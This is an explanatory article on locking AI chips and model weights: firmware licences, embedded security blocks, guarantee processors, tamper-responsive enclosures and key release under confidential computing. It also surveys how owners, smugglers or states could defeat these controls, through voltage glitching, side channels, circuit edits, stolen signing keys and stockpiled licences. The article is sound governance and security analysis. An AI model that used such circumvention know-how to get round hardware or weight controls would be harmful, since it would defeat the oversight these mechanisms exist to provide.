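# Hardware locks and remote disablement for controlling dangerous AI systems

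## What can be locked, and against whom

Hardware locks and remote disablement are two proposed ways to keep powerful AI systems from unauthorised users. A hardware lock is a part of a chip, or of the equipment around it, that keeps the chip from working without permission. Remote disablement means stopping a device from a distance after it has left its maker. Both ideas predate these AI systems. Some nuclear weapons carry permissive action links, which prevent arming without the right code, and the owner of a lost phone can wipe it remotely. Most of the proposals for AI have not been put into practice, and nobody has tested such a lock at scale.

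### Weights and chips

Two parts of an AI system might be locked: the model's weights and the chips that run it. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and for most practical purposes they are the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) wrote that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage, and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and, according to RAND, needs only two more things to run the model. The first is computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The second is the model's architecture, the layout the numbers fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

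The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of the technical literature discusses Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator with 80 billion transistors. Anyone with a readable copy of a model's weights still needs accelerators to run the model.

Unlike chips, model weights can be copied perfectly and at almost no cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also held that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the developer publishes it. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time.

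A lock on weights fails completely once one readable copy gets out, but a lock on chips can fail many times and still be worth having, because someone who forces one chip gains only that chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore sets the goal of a chip lock as preventing unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more. This advantage disappears if one successful attack unlocks every chip, as stealing a master key would.

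Engineers can make weights harder to copy by tying them to hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes encrypted weights that only a verified, protected part of a processor can decrypt. It also describes a more radical product from the company Taalas, which builds a model's weights permanently into a chip's transistors. That leaves no separate file to pass around, and the model is as hard to duplicate as the chip.

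### How a chip gets permission to run

Suppose an accelerator in a data centre in Malaysia may run only with a licence from an authoriser somewhere else, perhaps its maker or a regulator. When it powers on, the chip loads its firmware, the low-level code stored on the device. A chip with secure boot runs that code only if it carries the maker's digital signature. The maker creates this signature with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the data centre's staff rewrite the firmware to remove the licence check, the signature no longer matches and the chip does not start.

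In Petrie's design, the chip requests a licence by generating a nonce, a long random number used only once, and sending it to the authoriser through the owner's network. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds a fixed amount to a stored usage allowance. Each authorised operation subtracts one from the allowance. The chip stops when the allowance reaches zero, and the allowance also starts at zero whenever someone turns the chip on.

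The nonce stops anyone from reusing an old licence. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128 possible values. Assuming 36 trillion licences have already been issued, Petrie calculates that the chance of a new nonce matching an old one is about 36 × 10^12 / 2^128, or one in 10^25.

If the authoriser also wants to know what it is licensing, the chip can supply an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. The statement is useful only if the operator cannot falsify it, so the chip prepares it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that this check can work without the user handing over sensitive data.

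A chip needs only a public key to check a licence, so it holds no secret that an attacker could steal. To sign an attestation, however, it needs its own private key, and anyone who extracted that key could forge the chip's attestations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current chips can withstand physical attempts to extract such a key.

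All of these parts are familiar technology. iPhones use similar mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, and many video games use them against cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 already has secure boot, attestation and a trusted execution environment.

### Reporting, licensing and shutting off

Public debate tends to run together three functions that such parts can serve.

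The mildest measure is to report a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a signed answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. An operator can add delay to make a chip look farther away than it is, but can make it look nearer only if a device closer to the server holds the chip's key and answers for it. Reporting does not disable the chip, so someone still has to act on the report.

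A licence requirement goes further than location verification, because the chip does not work without permission. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) lists location verification as a way to detect smuggling and "offline licensing" as a separate mechanism to make smuggled chips useless.

A "kill switch" usually means a way to shut hardware off from outside. Nvidia rejected the idea in its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, comparing it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Yet a company that rejects a kill switch can evidently still accept location reporting. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to use its own location tool.

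In 2025 Reuters described a plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting. The Chip Security Act now before Congress would only track chips, not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), and Foster intends to propose operating licences in a separate bill next year.

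The functions are connected. An authoriser can make a licence depend on a location report, so that a chip in the wrong country gets no renewal. Whether a licence also works as an off-switch depends on when it expires. Nobody can use a permanent licence to stop the chip later, but if the licence lapses every week, whoever signs the renewals can stop the chip by withholding one.

An off-switch can stop a chip when it receives a signal, or it can let the chip run only while its permission is current. Someone who steals a chip can defeat the first kind by unplugging the network cable, and Petrie argues that there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places. The second kind stops the chip when its permission expires, so a smuggler has to keep the chip connected to the authoriser to keep using it. Under Petrie's rules, a chip that someone unplugs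 and ships abroad arrives with an allowance of zero.

Honest users' chips also stop if the connection to the authoriser fails. To reduce this risk, Petrie proposes making licences last for days and planning to deliver them by satellite or by hand. The chip itself never needs the internet, since someone can carry the nonce out and the licence in on a storage device. Losing every copy of the signing key would be worse, because no chip could ever renew its licence again.

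### Three adversaries

Whether a lock is good enough depends on who is trying to open it, and three adversaries cover most of the cases.

Resellers of stolen or smuggled goods profit only if someone else will pay for them, so a lock works against resellers if it ruins the resale price. Chip resellers often buy with false papers. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on the governance of computing power, told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that shell companies import chips legally into a third country, relabel them and ship them on to China, in lots from a handful up to 10,000. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. Reselling model weights is easier, since the thief can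 sell the same file repeatedly.

The owner, who may be an ordinary company trying to escape a rule or the customer at the end of a smuggling chain, has permanent physical possession of the chips. An owner can open many chips in private and keep trying after ruining some. Ansari considers commercially available tools sufficient to read secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or to disturb its voltage so that a check gives the wrong result. Chipmakers did not design today's chips to resist this adversary. The H100's protections serve cloud companies that rent one machine to several customers, and a RAND study that Ansari quotes found that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A tamper-evident chip, which shows afterwards that someone opened it, may be enough if the owner fears inspection, but the chip has to resist the attack itself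 if the owner openly defies inspectors.

A state with a laboratory can strip a chip down, map its circuits and edit them with a focused ion beam. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that licences added to current chips through firmware are "very unlikely" to be secure against states. Ansari agrees that states can carry out such attacks but doubts that they can repeat them on thousands of chips. Ansari sees a greater danger in a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run. That seems right, provided that what the laboratory learns from the first chip doesn't make the rest much easier to attack.

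Access distinguishes these adversaries better than money does. The main adversary Petrie considers is a clandestine private project with $1 billion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale from RAND's earlier work on weights. The top level is a great power's highest-priority operation, which also has $1 billion, and about 1,000 people. The bottom level is one person with $1,000 and a few days. In the middle are criminal groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and insiders who have far less money but already have access. The scale describes operations against an organisation, so it is more relevant to stealing weights and signing keys than to opening chips.

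### Five ways a lock fails

A lock can fail by forgery, when someone guesses the code or produces a false permission that passes the check. A well-made signature is practically impossible to guess, so the risk is a weakness in the underlying mathematics. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect the elliptic-curve signatures in Petrie's main design. Such weaknesses are a particular problem for chip locks because a method wired into a chip stays there for the chip's life, whereas a website can change its cryptography with an update. Petrie anticipates this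 and proposes several different kinds of check on each chip, some of them resistant to quantum computers.

In a bypass, the attacker gets around the check without attacking the code. Voltage attacks and circuit edits do this, as does using any route through the chip that the designer forgot to put behind the lock. Physical possession of the chip helps more with bypass than with other ways of defeating the lock, and the attacker usually has to repeat at least part of the work on each chip.

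The key may also be stolen or misused. A thief with the authoriser's private key can sign unlimited licences, and every chip that trusts the key will accept them. Petrie suggests using separate keys for separate batches of chips, and requiring a quorum of several independent key-holders to sign a licence. A quorum also offers some protection against the rightful holders, who might cut off a lawful user for political or commercial reasons. No improvement to the chip can prevent that, because the chip cannot detect why a licence was withheld.

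A lock can also fail because nobody switches it on or someone sets it up wrongly. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had experts rate the ways in which an AI developer's secrets might leak, misconfiguration was among the few that the experts thought feasible even for an amateur with $1,000. Optional locks can fail in the same way. Nvidia accepts software controls that the customer operates, which may help a customer whose chips are stolen but don't restrain one who prefers to leave them off.

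Finally, the user may switch to something unlocked, such as a model whose weights are already public or a chip from a maker outside the scheme. The lock then achieves little, even if nobody breaks it. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* recounts that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that export limits give the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei. The same argument applies to locks. Its strength depends on how good the rival chips are, and the assessments that Ansari collects disagree, ranging from years or decades behind recent Western designs to approaching parity with them.

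Older chips can also substitute for locked ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Ansari cites an estimate that locked chips, once developed, would need four more years to spread widely enough. If the trend held, the computing power needed for a task that is dangerous today would halve six times in those four years, to about one sixty-fourth, and chips sold before the locks arrived could supply it.

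## Locks designed for AI chips

The quickest way to lock an accelerator is to change its firmware, because that needs no new chip. CNAS and RAND both proposed licences for chips in January 2024, and a few months later *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) turned the proposal into a step-by-step design. In 2025 Petrie proposed a lock spread through the chip's circuits, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) described a separate processor that checks what the chip is computing. Of the three designs, the firmware lock gives the least protection against someone who can work on the chip in a laboratory.

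### A licence check in firmware

The firmware scheme is called offline licensing. A regulator signs each licence, a small file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

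After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has already accepted, that the allowance of cycles is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. That key is part of the signed firmware, so the owner cannot swap it. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and begins work. The meter counts down as the chip runs, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it reports an error and stays halted. The owner can load several licences in advance, so the chip needs no connection to the regulator while it works.

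Two hardware features are essential. The first is secure boot with rollback protection, which uses a counter that only goes up to stop the chip from loading firmware older than a set version. Without it, an owner could reinstall firmware that predates the licence check. The second is permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite, where the chip keeps its identity and the last serial number. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists rollback protection, and Petrie infers from this that the chip must also have such memory.

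It is not known how much of that memory is free. The memory probably consists of eFuses, tiny links that a chip can blow once and never restore, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be unused. If every licence uses up one bit and the chip has 100 to spare, each licence has to last at least 18 days to cover a five-year life. With 20 bits, each has to last at least three months. As a fallback for chips without enough memory, Petrie suggests having the chip send the regulator a request containing random data each time it starts, an idea that became central to the later hardware design.

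Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and a year to deployment. The estimate was based partly on Nvidia's use of firmware in 2021 to limit cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards, which is harder because the card has to detect what kind of work it is doing. The figures are rough, and Petrie had no access to the chips' internal designs. The schedule also depends on the maker's willingness, because only the maker can sign the firmware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that makers would need a legal mandate.

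Owners can resist in several ways without opening the chip. An owner who expects to be cut off can stockpile licences, since unused ones stay valid. Petrie suggests that the regulator require an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before signing new ones. Flawed firmware is harder to deal with, because if the maker signs a vulnerable version, any chip whose rollback counter has not yet passed that version can run it indefinitely.

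Petrie conceded in 2024 that the scheme was open to physical attack, and the 2025 paper explains why: firmware locks have single points of failure. The lock depends on one signature check at start-up, one meter and one stored number, and it fails if any one of them is defeated. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks the signature, so that unauthorised firmware passes.

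The 2024 defence was that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets a similarly modest goal for firmware locks, which would supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. By that standard, the design is convincing against a reseller, but much less so against an owner with a laboratory and a reason to run the same attack 10,000 times.

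### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) follows RAND in dividing any licensing scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The throttling action is what the chip does when the licence runs out, and it need not stop the chip altogether. The meter could measure energy use, arithmetic operations, data moved to memory or data exchanged with other chips. A chip that measures several of these can compare them, which makes a single falsified reading easier to detect. Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because every accelerator can count them and because they track running time, which is easy to write into a regulation.

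In RAND's own version, as Ansari describes it, a chip runs at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expires. Ten thousand unlicensed chips would do the work of at most 100 licensed ones, too little for a large training run. The owner could still start the machines, test them and install a new licence, so a lapse would be less disruptive than a complete halt.

However, nobody can withdraw permission for the remaining 1%, and its level is hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne discuss the same problem for a guaranteed minimum level of service. The authoriser loses much of its control if the minimum is too high, and the guarantee is of little use to the owner if it is too low. A security flaw in the minimum mode would also be permanent unless the owner agreed to a repair.

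Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, sells customers licences to unlock functions already present in a processor. It is good evidence that a company can build and sell a chip with some of its functions locked. It is weaker evidence that such a lock would resist attack, because a company avoiding Intel's fee has far less reason to break the lock than a state that wants 10,000 accelerators.

### Thousands of small locks

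Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of "security blocks", small circuits scattered across the chip. Each block makes its own nonce, checks its own licence, keeps its own usage allowance and does a small part of the chip's ordinary work. In Petrie's simplest example, the block is a switch that sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the block's allowance runs out, the switch stops working and the chip's results are wrong.

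When a chip with, say, 10,000 blocks powers on, every block's allowance is zero. A small controller on the chip collects a nonce from each block and sends the nonces out through the owner's network. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce, and the controller delivers each licence to the right block. Nobody has to trust the controller, because a corrupted one could lose licences but could not forge them.

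Owners cannot stockpile these licences, because each one is tied to a nonce that exists only inside a running chip. The block also needs no permanent record of old licences. However, the owner needs a new licence from the authoriser after every restart, whereas a chip under the firmware scheme could restart with an unused licence already on the machine.

The blocks take up little of the chip. Checking an elliptic-curve signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

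Ansari doubts the 40,000 figure because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that the design leaves out circuitry needed to protect against voltage attacks and against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use. Protecting secrets matters less here than Ansari implies, because a block that only verifies signatures holds no secret to read. Protection against voltage attacks is necessary, and Petrie mentions glitch detectors without totaling how much circuitry they would add. Even so, blocks ten times as large would take 5% of the chip, which would be a real expense for a chipmaker but would not rule the design out.

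The paper puts the number of past licences at 36 trillion, but the factors it lists multiply to 3.65 trillion: 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block per day, and five years of 365 days. The printed total fits the 10,000 blocks per chip that Petrie uses elsewhere. Using the smaller total lowers the chance of a repeated nonce from about 1 in 10^25 to 1 in 10^26, and both are negligible.

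Poor randomness could undermine this result. If a faulty or manipulated generator produced only 40 bits of real randomness, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible nonces, fewer than the number of past licences, and old licences would often match new nonces. Petrie therefore proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block.

The number of blocks also determines how much data a chip must send out and how many signatures it needs. Petrie expects a chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which may worry operators who isolate their machines to keep data from leaking. That figure again fits roughly 1,000 blocks, since 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes of nonces at 16 bytes each. At two licences a day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers could sign that quickly, but any quorum of key-holders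 would have to work automatically, because no committee could consider each request.

Having so many blocks helps because an attacker has to defeat them without breaking the chip. If a technique disables a block cleanly 999 times in 1,000, its chance of cleanly disabling all 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. An attacker who can tolerate a few dead blocks will do better, but the defender still has a very large advantage.

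That calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is the assumption most in need of testing. The blocks share a power supply, and identical circuits have the same design flaws. A logical flaw or stolen signing key that gets an attacker past one block also gets the attacker past every copy. Petrie suggests varying when each block makes its check, so that one voltage disturbance cannot affect them all, and mixing several kinds of block on the same chip.

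One of these alternatives replaces the random nonce with a block number and a counter. Daily licences for five years would use up about 2,000 antifuses. Antifuses are the reverse of eFuses, as they start as open links and a high voltage permanently closes them. Another alternative uses a secret key shared with the authoriser instead of a public key. This guards against a future quantum computer but puts a secret on the chip that attackers could find.

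A third kind of block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret. About 25 of the next 50 bits would still be unknown, leaving 2^25 combinations, which would take about a year to try at one guess a second. This is weak by the standards of cryptography, but the block uses no cryptography, so a mathematical discovery that broke every signature scheme would not affect it.

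An attacker could also look for work the chip can do that doesn't pass through any block. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout until every path runs through several blocks. Editing the circuits directly is difficult because the features on current accelerators are smaller than most ion-beam tools can resolve. Petrie would also place the lock's transistors right beside the ones they control, so that a slip during editing ruins the chip.

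Adding more blocks also raises the risk for lawful owners, since one faulty block can stop an authorized chip from working. If one block in a million failed each year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail annually. Petrie accepts that flaws could prevent legitimate use and expects chipmakers to control the risk as they do for the many other circuits on a chip.

### A processor that checks the work

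An off-switch can only let a chip run or stop it. A government that wants to permit ordinary commercial use of AI but forbid very large training runs needs a mechanism that can distinguish between them. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed a certified layer of firmware that checks a chip's work against rules set by several countries together, such as a limit on the size of a computation. The name stands for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are flexible because the agreed parties can change the rules without replacing the hardware.

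Petrie and Aarne describe a design with two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks that the rules are followed, and a secure enclosure keeps the owner from tampering with the processor or the accelerator.

Suppose a rule limits each training run to 10^26 operations. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, the developer's software reports each step of the computation as it happens, including which data went in, what the chip did with them and where the result went. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the steps and compares its results with those reported. It then adds up the operations that contributed to the model, including those done on other chips, and signs a certificate that the total stayed within the limit. A regulator sees the certificate but not the model. The processor can also stop the accelerator to enforce the rule.

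The guarantee processor can be much smaller than the chip it supervises. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to check the work of one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, or about 0.5% of the total. If someone falsified 1,000 steps and the processor tested each with a probability of 1 in 192, it would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. This holds only if the cheater cannot predict which steps will be tested and the processor sees the real data.

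For the second condition, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", which puts the guarantee processor on the path that data must take to enter or leave the accelerator. The most practical place is the network card, because data-centre operators can already replace it with one from another company. The card has direct access to the data passing between servers, but it has to read the accelerator's memory through other components, and a sophisticated owner might make those components return false data. A processor inside the accelerator would be harder to feed false data, but only the chipmaker could install it.

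Checking reduces performance. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between accelerators would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%, unless dedicated circuits did the work. As a rough guide, they treat 1 to 2% overhead as tolerable in ordinary circumstances and 5% if a regulation requires it. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much a processor on the data path would slow the chip down.

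Ansari also compares the two hardware designs. Scattered blocks provide redundancy but are exposed. An enclosed processor lets the designer concentrate every defence on one perimeter, but an attacker who breaks through it defeats everything inside. Ansari prefers the enclosed processor for international agreements. It seems possible to combine the designs, with an enclosed processor applying the detailed rules and scattered blocks stopping the chip if someone removes that processor, but the combination would have the engineering problems of both.

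### Proving the past and binding the future

The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive, and the right choice depends on what the owner is promising.

Suppose a country declares that it trained no model above an agreed limit last year. The guarantee processors hold signed records of the work, and inspectors visit to check that the enclosures are intact. If they are, the inspectors can rely on the records. If many are broken, the inspectors have caught the country tampering, whatever the records contain. Tamper evidence is enough in this case because the inspectors only need to know whether to believe records of past work.

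Suppose the same country promises not to exceed the limit next year, but halfway through the year it leaves the agreement, breaks open the enclosures and removes the guarantee processors. The broken seals prove the violation, but the country no longer cares about being caught, and it now has thousands of unrestricted accelerators. To enforce a limit on future use against such an owner, the enclosure must disable the accelerator before the owner can reach the controls.

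Petrie and Aarne describe how such an enclosure might work. A fine conductive mesh runs through its walls, and sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting or drilling changes the readings. The enclosure then destroys the chip, for example by discharging stored electricity through vulnerable circuits or by setting antifuses that must stay open for the chip to work. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

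A current accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall, and every opening is a possible way in for an attacker. A larger enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but more of the parts inside will fail, and opening it to replace them undermines its purpose. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators so that a sealed rack can keep running after a few fail. False alarms are also far more expensive in an enclosure that destroys its contents than in one that only shows a mark.

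Companies already sell small tamper-responsive devices for storing cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under the US government's standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. If that is right, tamper response can make it harder to leave an agreement but not impossible.

They therefore recommend starting with tamper evidence, which they think 2 to 10 person-years of work could adapt to data centres. Their estimates for the whole programme total about 40 to 90 person-years before the parts are combined, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million, which is very little by the AI industry's standards. They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and have no working prototype.

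### How long a licence should last

Whichever lock a chip has, someone must decide how long a licence lasts. A short licence stops a stolen chip sooner, but it also means that a shorter outage is enough to stop a lawful user.

Under the firmware scheme, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, but it keeps any licence it has not started. If a company with 10,000 accelerators stores one spare licence for each chip, thieves who take the chips and the spares get a week of use from seven-day licences, or three months from 90-day licences. If instead the authoriser's servers fail for ten days, and the chips' current licences run out on staggered dates, about 4,300 chips with seven-day licences use up their spares and stop before service returns, while none stop with 90-day licences.

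The company can protect itself by storing two spare seven-day licences for each chip. Every chip then has at least 14 days of licensed use left if its power stays on, and the ten-day outage stops none of them. The drawback is that thieves get two weeks of use, though this is still far less than three months. With no spares, thieves would get nothing, but any chip that restarted during an outage would stay off. The total stock of unused licences should therefore last a little longer than the worst outage the authoriser expects.

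In the embedded design, an owner cannot store spare licences, so thieves who unplug the chips get no usable licence, however long its term was. The term matters when an owner keeps the chips in place and powered on and defies the authoriser, or when a regulator needs to halt work quickly because a model has proved dangerous. Where theft is the main worry, embedded locks could therefore use longer licences than firmware locks, which would better protect lawful owners from outages as long as the chips stay on.

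Most of these schemes limit permission by the amount of computation rather than by time, so an owner can leave chips idle and save the allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of use, or building in a secure clock so that permission expires on a set date.

Licence length also determines how quickly rules can change. A flexHEG licence can state the oldest set of rules that the chip may run under, so that a chip cannot renew without installing the new ones. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but mean more work for operators, particularly those who keep their machines offline. Petrie and Aarne point to data diodes, which pass data in only one direction and could let licences in automatically without letting anything out. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large an allowance should be,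 and there is probably no single answer. A regulator could reasonably give a long licence to a data centre it inspects and a short one to a buyer in a country where chips often go missing.

### Chips already sold

Hardware locks would take years to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a change to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. After the new chips go on sale, another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older ones stopped being useful for developing the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when chipmakers begin serious work. If they began in January 2027, locked chips would replace the older ones for this purpose between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

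The second part of the estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and nobody retired a chip, those sold before the locks arrived would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. Their share would shrink more slowly if sales of new chips slowed. But the old chips would still provide as much computing power as existed in the whole world when the first locked chip went on sale, and better algorithms would make each of them more useful.

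Only a firmware update or add-on hardware can put a lock on chips that customers already have. Under Petrie's scheme, a government could order owners to install the update. Where it lacks that power, the maker could make the update a condition of the warranty, or the US could require it of any buyer who wants routine approval for future purchases. Attestation would then prove that a chip had the new firmware and could not return to the old version. Adding an enclosure or a new network card is harder, because someone has to install it at the data centre with the owner's permission.

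These measures all depend on owners having something to lose. A cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of chips would probably comply. Someone who buys smuggled chips has no warranty and no prospect of an approved purchase, and can keep the old firmware for as long as the chips work. No published design can lock the chips that such a buyer already has. Locks can still limit what the buyer gets next, so it matters how soon they are introduced. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without any lock grows with every year of delay.

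CNAS proposed dealing with the delay in stages. Exported chips would first get a licence check in firmware, as an extra precaution on sales that would go ahead anyway. Later chips would be tamper-evident, for use in places inspectors can visit. Governments would wait until after that stage to rely on chips meant to withstand attack without inspection. This order seems sensible so long as nobody relies on an early stage for the protection of a later one. For example, a firmware check should not justify an export that would be too dangerous without a lock.

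### Untested designs

A careful reader can establish a lot from a design on paper, including that the chip will reject a copied licence, that the blocks fit on the chip, and that losing the network connection does not unlock anything. Reviewers can also find mistakes this way, such as the one in the licence count.

Other questions can't be answered from a diagram because they depend on how physical chips behave. These include whether one voltage disturbance would upset a single block or a thousand, and how often a tamper sensor would destroy an honest owner's accelerator in a hot, vibrating server rack. To find faults introduced during manufacture, which a diagram also can't show, Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the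 time, but the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration among 80 billion transistors.

The most important unknown is how much it costs to unlock each further chip after an attacker has unlocked the first. If the first takes $10 million of laboratory work and each further chip costs $100,000 in labour and ruined parts, unlocking 10,000 would cost just over $1 billion, the entire budget of the adversary Petrie has in mind, and the design would succeed. If the laboratory finds a shortcut that reduces the cost to $1,000 per chip, the total would be $20 million, less than the chips are worth, and the design would fail. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the cost per chip is difficult to estimate even for the best existing enclosures.

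Testing whether the locks can withstand attack means paying skilled people to try to break them. Petrie wants the testers to be independent of the chipmakers, who have reasons to limit spending on the tests and avoid disrupting their customers. He also suggests rewarding anyone who privately reports a flaw. Some of this work can begin before anyone builds a new chip. CNAS proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of AI chips already on sale. A firmware lock would depend on those same features.

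## Locks on model weights

Encryption can protect a model's weights on a disk or a network cable, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, because producing each word requires arithmetic on the actual numbers. A readable copy therefore exists somewhere in the machine for as long as the model is in use. Homomorphic encryption methods would avoid this by calculating with the numbers while they stay encrypted, but Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, considered them impractical for wide use. For now, a lock on weights has to control where the readable copy exists and who can access it.

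The usual approach is confidential computing, which runs the model inside a trusted execution environment and encrypts the data that goes in and out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each called it essential for protecting their most capable models, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026). Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into commercial service.

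### How a key reaches the weights

Suppose a developer rents a cloud server and does not want the cloud company's staff to copy its model. The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the decryption key on a key server that it controls. The staff can still copy the encrypted file, but they can't use it without the key.

When the rented machine starts, it produces an attestation that includes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes Intel and Nvidia equipment on which this attestation has two parts, one for the protected virtual machine on the central processor and one for the accelerator.

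The key server checks that the signatures are valid, that the hardware is running in its protected mode, and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved. If all three checks pass, it sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The software there decrypts the weights and loads them onto the accelerators. If any check fails, the key server sends nothing, and the staff have only the encrypted file. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes almost the same sequence for phones and laptops, where the likely thief is the device's owner.

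An attestation identifies the software but does not prove that it is safe. If an approved version contains a function that writes the weights to an ordinary disk, the key server will still release the key to it. An insider who can get a malicious version onto the approved list therefore does not need to attack the hardware. Checking attestations is also laborious. Gekker and colleagues found no common format for attestations from different makers' chips.

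### What withholding the key stops

A developer can withdraw permission by setting the key server to reject further requests. After that, new machines cannot decrypt the file, and neither can old machines that have restarted and lost their copy of the key.

If the developer revokes the key, servers already running the model can continue until someone restarts them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a server normally loads the weights once and keeps them in the accelerator's memory for as long as the service runs, which may cover millions of requests.

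To stop them sooner, the protected software must periodically request permission again and erase the weights if none arrives. The developer can enforce this by approving only software that does so. This works much like a chip licence, and it is just as hard to decide how long each permission should last. It also needs a clock or counter that the operator cannot turn back.

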